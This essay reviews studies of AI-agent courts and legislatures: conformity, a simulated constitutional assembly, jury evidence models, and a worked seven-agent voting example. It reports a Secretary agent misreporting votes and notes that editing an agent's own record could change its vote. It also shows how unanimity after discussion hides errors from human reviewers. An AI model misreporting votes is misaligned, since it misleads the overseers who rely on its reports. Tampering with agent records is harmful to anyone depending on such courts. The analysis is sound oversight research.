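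Each debater first wrote three or four articles alone. The Secretary pooled them without names, and the debaters commented on them without seeing one another's comments. After reading a summary, each made a final argument. The Secretary then drafted the constitution, and the debaters voted on every point. The sessions produced 627 clauses and 3,447 votes.

In two model families, the Hegemon voted for every provision in every session. Mistral's did so in four sessions, and that of Elephant Alpha, a model whose developer is undisclosed, did so in two. Ricaud and Galushko call these two failures to oppose "mechanistically distinct", but in their descriptions of both, the Hegemon's first proposals already looked like everyone else's. It wrote those before seeing any other proposal, so peer pressure can't explain the failure.

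Training may make Elephant and Mistral reluctant to propose authoritarian rules. But they also rarely dissented in other roles. As the Libertarian, Elephant never voted against a provision and Mistral did so 3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Gemini. The two models may simply approve most of what they read.

Other Hegemons did resist, and the one played by GLM-4.5-Air voted against 93.9% of provisions. But constitutions from sessions with and without a Hegemon covered the same themes in about the same proportions, even in families where it stayed in character. One vote in six can't defeat a provision under majority rule. A lone opponent can therefore affect the text only by persuading others, which the Hegemon apparently didn't do.

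Debate changed the text modestly. About half of the final clauses closely resembled an opening proposal. To isolate the effect of the debate, Ricaud and Galushko had a separate model draft each constitution twice, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the debate. With the debate, clauses on equality and non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9% of the text, and clauses on transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%. The clauses were no more novel after debate. The study did not test agents revising their proposals alone, so some of the shift may come from writing a second time.

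Speaking order seems to have mattered more than opposition. The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the clauses whose source could be traced, against about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the alphabetical order of the agents' files, which put the expert first in every session. Because the order never varied, the expert's reference documents or expertise could also explain some of its influence. The Secretary was instructed to be neutral but misreported some votes.

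Many clauses required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier state or rewrote its values, but none of the 40 assemblies addressed whether that consent would still bind the altered agent. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, 27 demanded due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to carry it out. The instructions asked for only a few short articles, which left little room for such detail, but a debate also can't expose a problem that no member notices.

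### The argument against relying on size

The experiments on conformity suggest an argument about any court or legislature made of agents:

1. A body checks others only if its members can reach a different judgement and voice it.
2. Agents that read their peers' answers, or meet a claim backed by authority, move towards them further than the evidence warrants.
3. This holds for disputes and rule-making as well as for quizzes and code.
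4. Separate offices and written charters do not prevent it.

It follows that agent courts and legislatures whose members talk before voting check others less well than their size suggests.

### Members with different evidence

A court with one judge can check the agents that appear before it, so a body can be a check without internal disagreement. Disagreement matters once there are more members, who add something if they can catch mistakes the first one misses. They can also bring evidence, but the others can use it only if members share it. The need to share evidence is the best argument for discussion before voting.

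Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, analyse when such an exchange works, using a mathematical model without language models. A group of jurors chooses between two options. For example, 60 pieces of evidence might favour the better option and 40 the worse one. Each juror studies the same number of pieces, picked at random, and votes for the side that more of them support. Any juror who disagrees with the majority then reveals all their evidence for their own side, and everyone counts again. This continues until nobody has anything new to reveal.

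In a very large group, the outcome depends on how much each juror studied. (The theorem covers odd numbers, which rule out ties in a juror's first count.)

- **39 pieces or fewer.** The first majority is right. The dissenters then reveal all 40 pieces for the worse option. No juror holds more than 39 pieces for the better one, so everyone switches. Nobody is left to object, and the group never hears the other 60 pieces.
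- **Between 41 and 63 pieces.** Most jurors switch to the worse option, but a few hold more than 40 pieces for the better one. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal all 60 pieces and the group returns to the right answer.
- **69 pieces or more.** Most jurors know enough to keep their first, correct answer.

The same can happen in a small group. In one of Bauer and Haret's examples, two of three jurors are right at first, but all three agree on the wrong verdict after the dissenter reveals two pieces of evidence.

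The jurors in this model count the evidence correctly and don't copy one another or defer to anyone's title, but the group still fails because only dissenters have to speak. If every juror disclosed everything they had, a very large group would see all 100 pieces of evidence and choose correctly. The model assumes that every piece counts equally and that jurors can't misread or reject evidence, and the second assumption makes its conditions more favorable than a real discussion.

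For an agent court, these findings favour exchanging evidence before opinions. Agents that have all read the same case file have little new evidence to give one another, so their discussion mostly passes on conclusions. Agents that have read different files do need to exchange evidence, but conversation is a poor way to do it, because the groups in Wan and colleagues' study dropped many critical facts as they talked. A shared written file would keep both sides' evidence, whichever side was in the majority.

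### How much of the movement goes beyond the evidence

Many of the changes agents make after reading their peers are corrections, so counting every change as harmful deference overstates the problem. Harmful deference is clearer when agents accept a message that contains no evidence, as most of the commercial models Kumar and Chopra tested did with a false note from a supposedly verified source. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never did, so the tendency varies widely among current models.

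A further objection is that agents often converge without any peers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this on policy questions with six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Six agents playing Korean citizens, three on each side of a question, discussed it for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority.

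Jang and colleagues then repeated the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place as they had in the debates. Peers had some effect, equal to about a third of an agent per group, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start. Asking GPT-6 Sol agents the question again, without discussion, changed 16% of their answers but left the groups close to evenly split. The agents apparently drifted towards a position the model already favoured as they wrote about the topic, whether or not they saw what the others wrote.

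Another test produced evidence against the idea that agents defer to their peers. Jang and colleagues gave each agent one argument against its current view and varied only the source. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no source. In five of the six models, more agents switched when it came from an expert than when it came from a fellow participant. Between 81% and 93% switched when the argument appeared to be their own writing.

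This finding doesn't contradict the experiments with unanimous peers, because one argument from one participant exerts much less pressure than six identical answers. It suggests that a false entry in an agent's own record may be more dangerous to a court than a persuasive argument from another agent. Anyone able to edit that record could change the agent's vote without joining the discussion.

The claim that agents change their answers unduly therefore needs narrowing. Agents sometimes follow peers or authorities without good reason, to a degree that depends on the model and the protocol. Copies of one model also shift their answers in the same direction without communicating. Both effects reduce the number of independent votes, but only the first results from communication, so keeping agents apart won't remove the second, which comes from their shared training.

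### From exam questions to disputes and rules

Much of the evidence on conformity comes from exam questions and models that are two or more years old. Newer models did better in several tests, but GPT-5.4 still followed false authority and GPT-6 Sol readily adopted other people's wording.

Applying the findings to courts is easier to defend than applying them to legislatures. If one agent complains that another delivered faulty code, the court has to decide whether the code works. Shu's seven judges had the same task, and one round of debate made them nearly unanimous. Other disputes depend on what a vague contract meant or whether an excuse was reasonable, and no hidden tests can settle those.

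There is little direct evidence on such cases. The jurors in Ersoz's study played characters from a film, and those in Wu's each decided alone. A direct test would give a panel of current models realistic disputes with known outcomes and compare its verdicts before discussion, after discussion and after private reconsideration.

Jang and colleagues' policy debates are the closest match to rule-making. Their agents converged strongly, but mostly not because they influenced one another. The loss of disagreement seen in quizzes therefore extends to legislatures, but it is doubtful that the cause is the same.

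### What separate offices can do

Some agents do keep to their assigned personas. GLM-4.5-Air's Hegemon opposed nearly everything, and most of the film jurors never changed their votes. But an opponent that votes against 94% of provisions does little to help the assembly find the bad ones. A useful office-holder has to tell good proposals from bad ones, and an instruction to oppose doesn't produce that skill.

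Telling an agent to be neutral or careful also does not reliably keep it independent. The Secretary misreported votes, and in the medical chain of Huang and colleagues, the agents assigned to check a plan accepted a senior clinician's wrong treatment. A title mostly affects how an agent talks and how others respond to it, but the agent still reads the same messages.

Separation can work better when it limits what each branch reads. In AgentCity, those who do the work never see the debate behind a contract, so the legislators' arguments can't sway them. But the legislators still read one another before their final vote, and the human adjudicators see how everyone voted. An adjudicator who knows that 180 of 200 agents backed a rule may take the number as evidence that the rule is sound, even if most of the 180 run on the same model.

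The fourth claim in the argument should therefore be weaker. A charter that only tells agents to be independent won't prevent conformity, but one that requires them to vote before seeing one another's opinions can prevent conformity to peers.

### A court of seven

Suppose a court of seven agents decides whether a contractor delivered the promised work. All have read the same file. Each would be right 80% of the time alone, and their errors are independent. If they vote before any discussion, their majority is right 96.7% of the time.

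Now suppose they announce their votes in turn. Each states its own view unless one side already leads by two votes, and then it joins that side. This rule is sensible for the individual because two votes from agents that are right 80% of the time outweigh its own opposing view by odds of 4 to 1.

The members can be taken in pairs. Both members of a pair reach the right view 64% of the time, both reach the wrong view 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. The first pair to agree decides the verdict, because everyone after them follows. If all three pairs disagree, the seventh member decides. The court is right with probability

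0.64 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32²) + 0.32³ × 0.8 = 0.9103 + 0.0262 = 0.9365.

The share of wrong verdicts rises from 3.3% to 6.3%, although every member has acted reasonably. A court can therefore become less accurate without the undue deference that the argument assumes.

A third court votes in secret and then holds a discussion in which everyone joins the majority. Its verdicts are exactly as accurate as the first court's, but always unanimous.

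| How the seven vote | Right verdicts | Unanimous verdicts | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In secret, before discussion | 96.7% | 21.0% | 1 in 16,385 |
| Aloud, joining any lead of two | 93.7% | 68.0% | 1 in 17 |
| In secret, then all join the majority | 96.7% | 100% | 1 in 30 |

In the third court, discussion removes the split votes that show which verdicts are most likely to be wrong. With secret votes, 14% of cases split four to three, and those cases contain 86% of the wrong verdicts, so a human could find most of the errors by reviewing only those cases. Once discussion has made every verdict unanimous, a human who picked cases at random would have to review 86% of them to find as many.

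Real agents' errors aren't independent. At the average correlation that Kohli found among nine judges, seven agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. A secret ballot therefore helps less, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, even if the agents haven't discussed the case. If the court's members run on the same model as the agents they judge, they may also share the mistake that caused the dispute.

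A better procedure would put both sides' evidence in one file and have each agent vote in secret, with reasons. The agents could then discuss the case and vote again, and the court would publish both sets of votes. The court could let an agent's later vote replace its earlier one only if the agent cites evidence that was missing from the file or a check that others can repeat. This rule would block some honest corrections of careless reasoning, but agents could make many of those corrections by privately reviewing their reasoning before the first vote.

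Agreement among agents is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that they reached it separately. A seven-to-nothing vote after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### A legislature that agrees

In a legislature, agreement can be the aim. Members with different interests may trade concessions until they find a budget that all can accept. Many of the questions a legislature faces have no right answer, so an agreement should be judged by whether it reflects the people or agents that the members represent.

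In the policy debates run by Jang and colleagues, the outcome depended more on the model and the question than on the agents' starting views. On six of seven questions, groups of six agents ended up with similar positions whether all six had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. Some groups finished with a majority for a view that no member had held at the start.

The members were also too alike to begin with. When two GPT-6 Sol personas had the same sex, age, education and region, they chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched on the same traits. Where surveys showed that one group favoured a policy more than another group did, the personas got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons, about what guessing would give.

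Jang and colleagues also built 498 agents from the records of people surveyed for a South Korean public consultation in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among real panelists who took a side, support for finishing them was 59.3% before a three-day discussion and 59.2% after it. After the simulated discussion, a majority of agents favored stopping construction with all six models. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the failure. The agents had only five facts about each person, far fewer than a real representative would know.

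Whoever chooses the model may have more influence over the law than the assembly's members do. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, GLM-4.5-Air devoted half of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12%. Giving each agent one vote doesn't address this, because an assembly of 200 agents running on one model counts that model's preferences 200 times. Giving seats to different models would help only where their preferences differ.

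Another option is to remind members of their mandate. When Jang and colleagues had agents restate their starting position in one line, far fewer changed sides. This would keep a representative closer to its principal, the person or organisation it speaks for, but it could also stop the representative from accepting a fair compromise. If no member can change position, the assembly could count the mandates without a debate.

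A developer could leave members free to change their positions and test whether their mandates matter by running the same debate several times with the starting positions reversed. If the assembly passes the same law every time, the members aren't representing anyone, even if the debate is lively and respectful.
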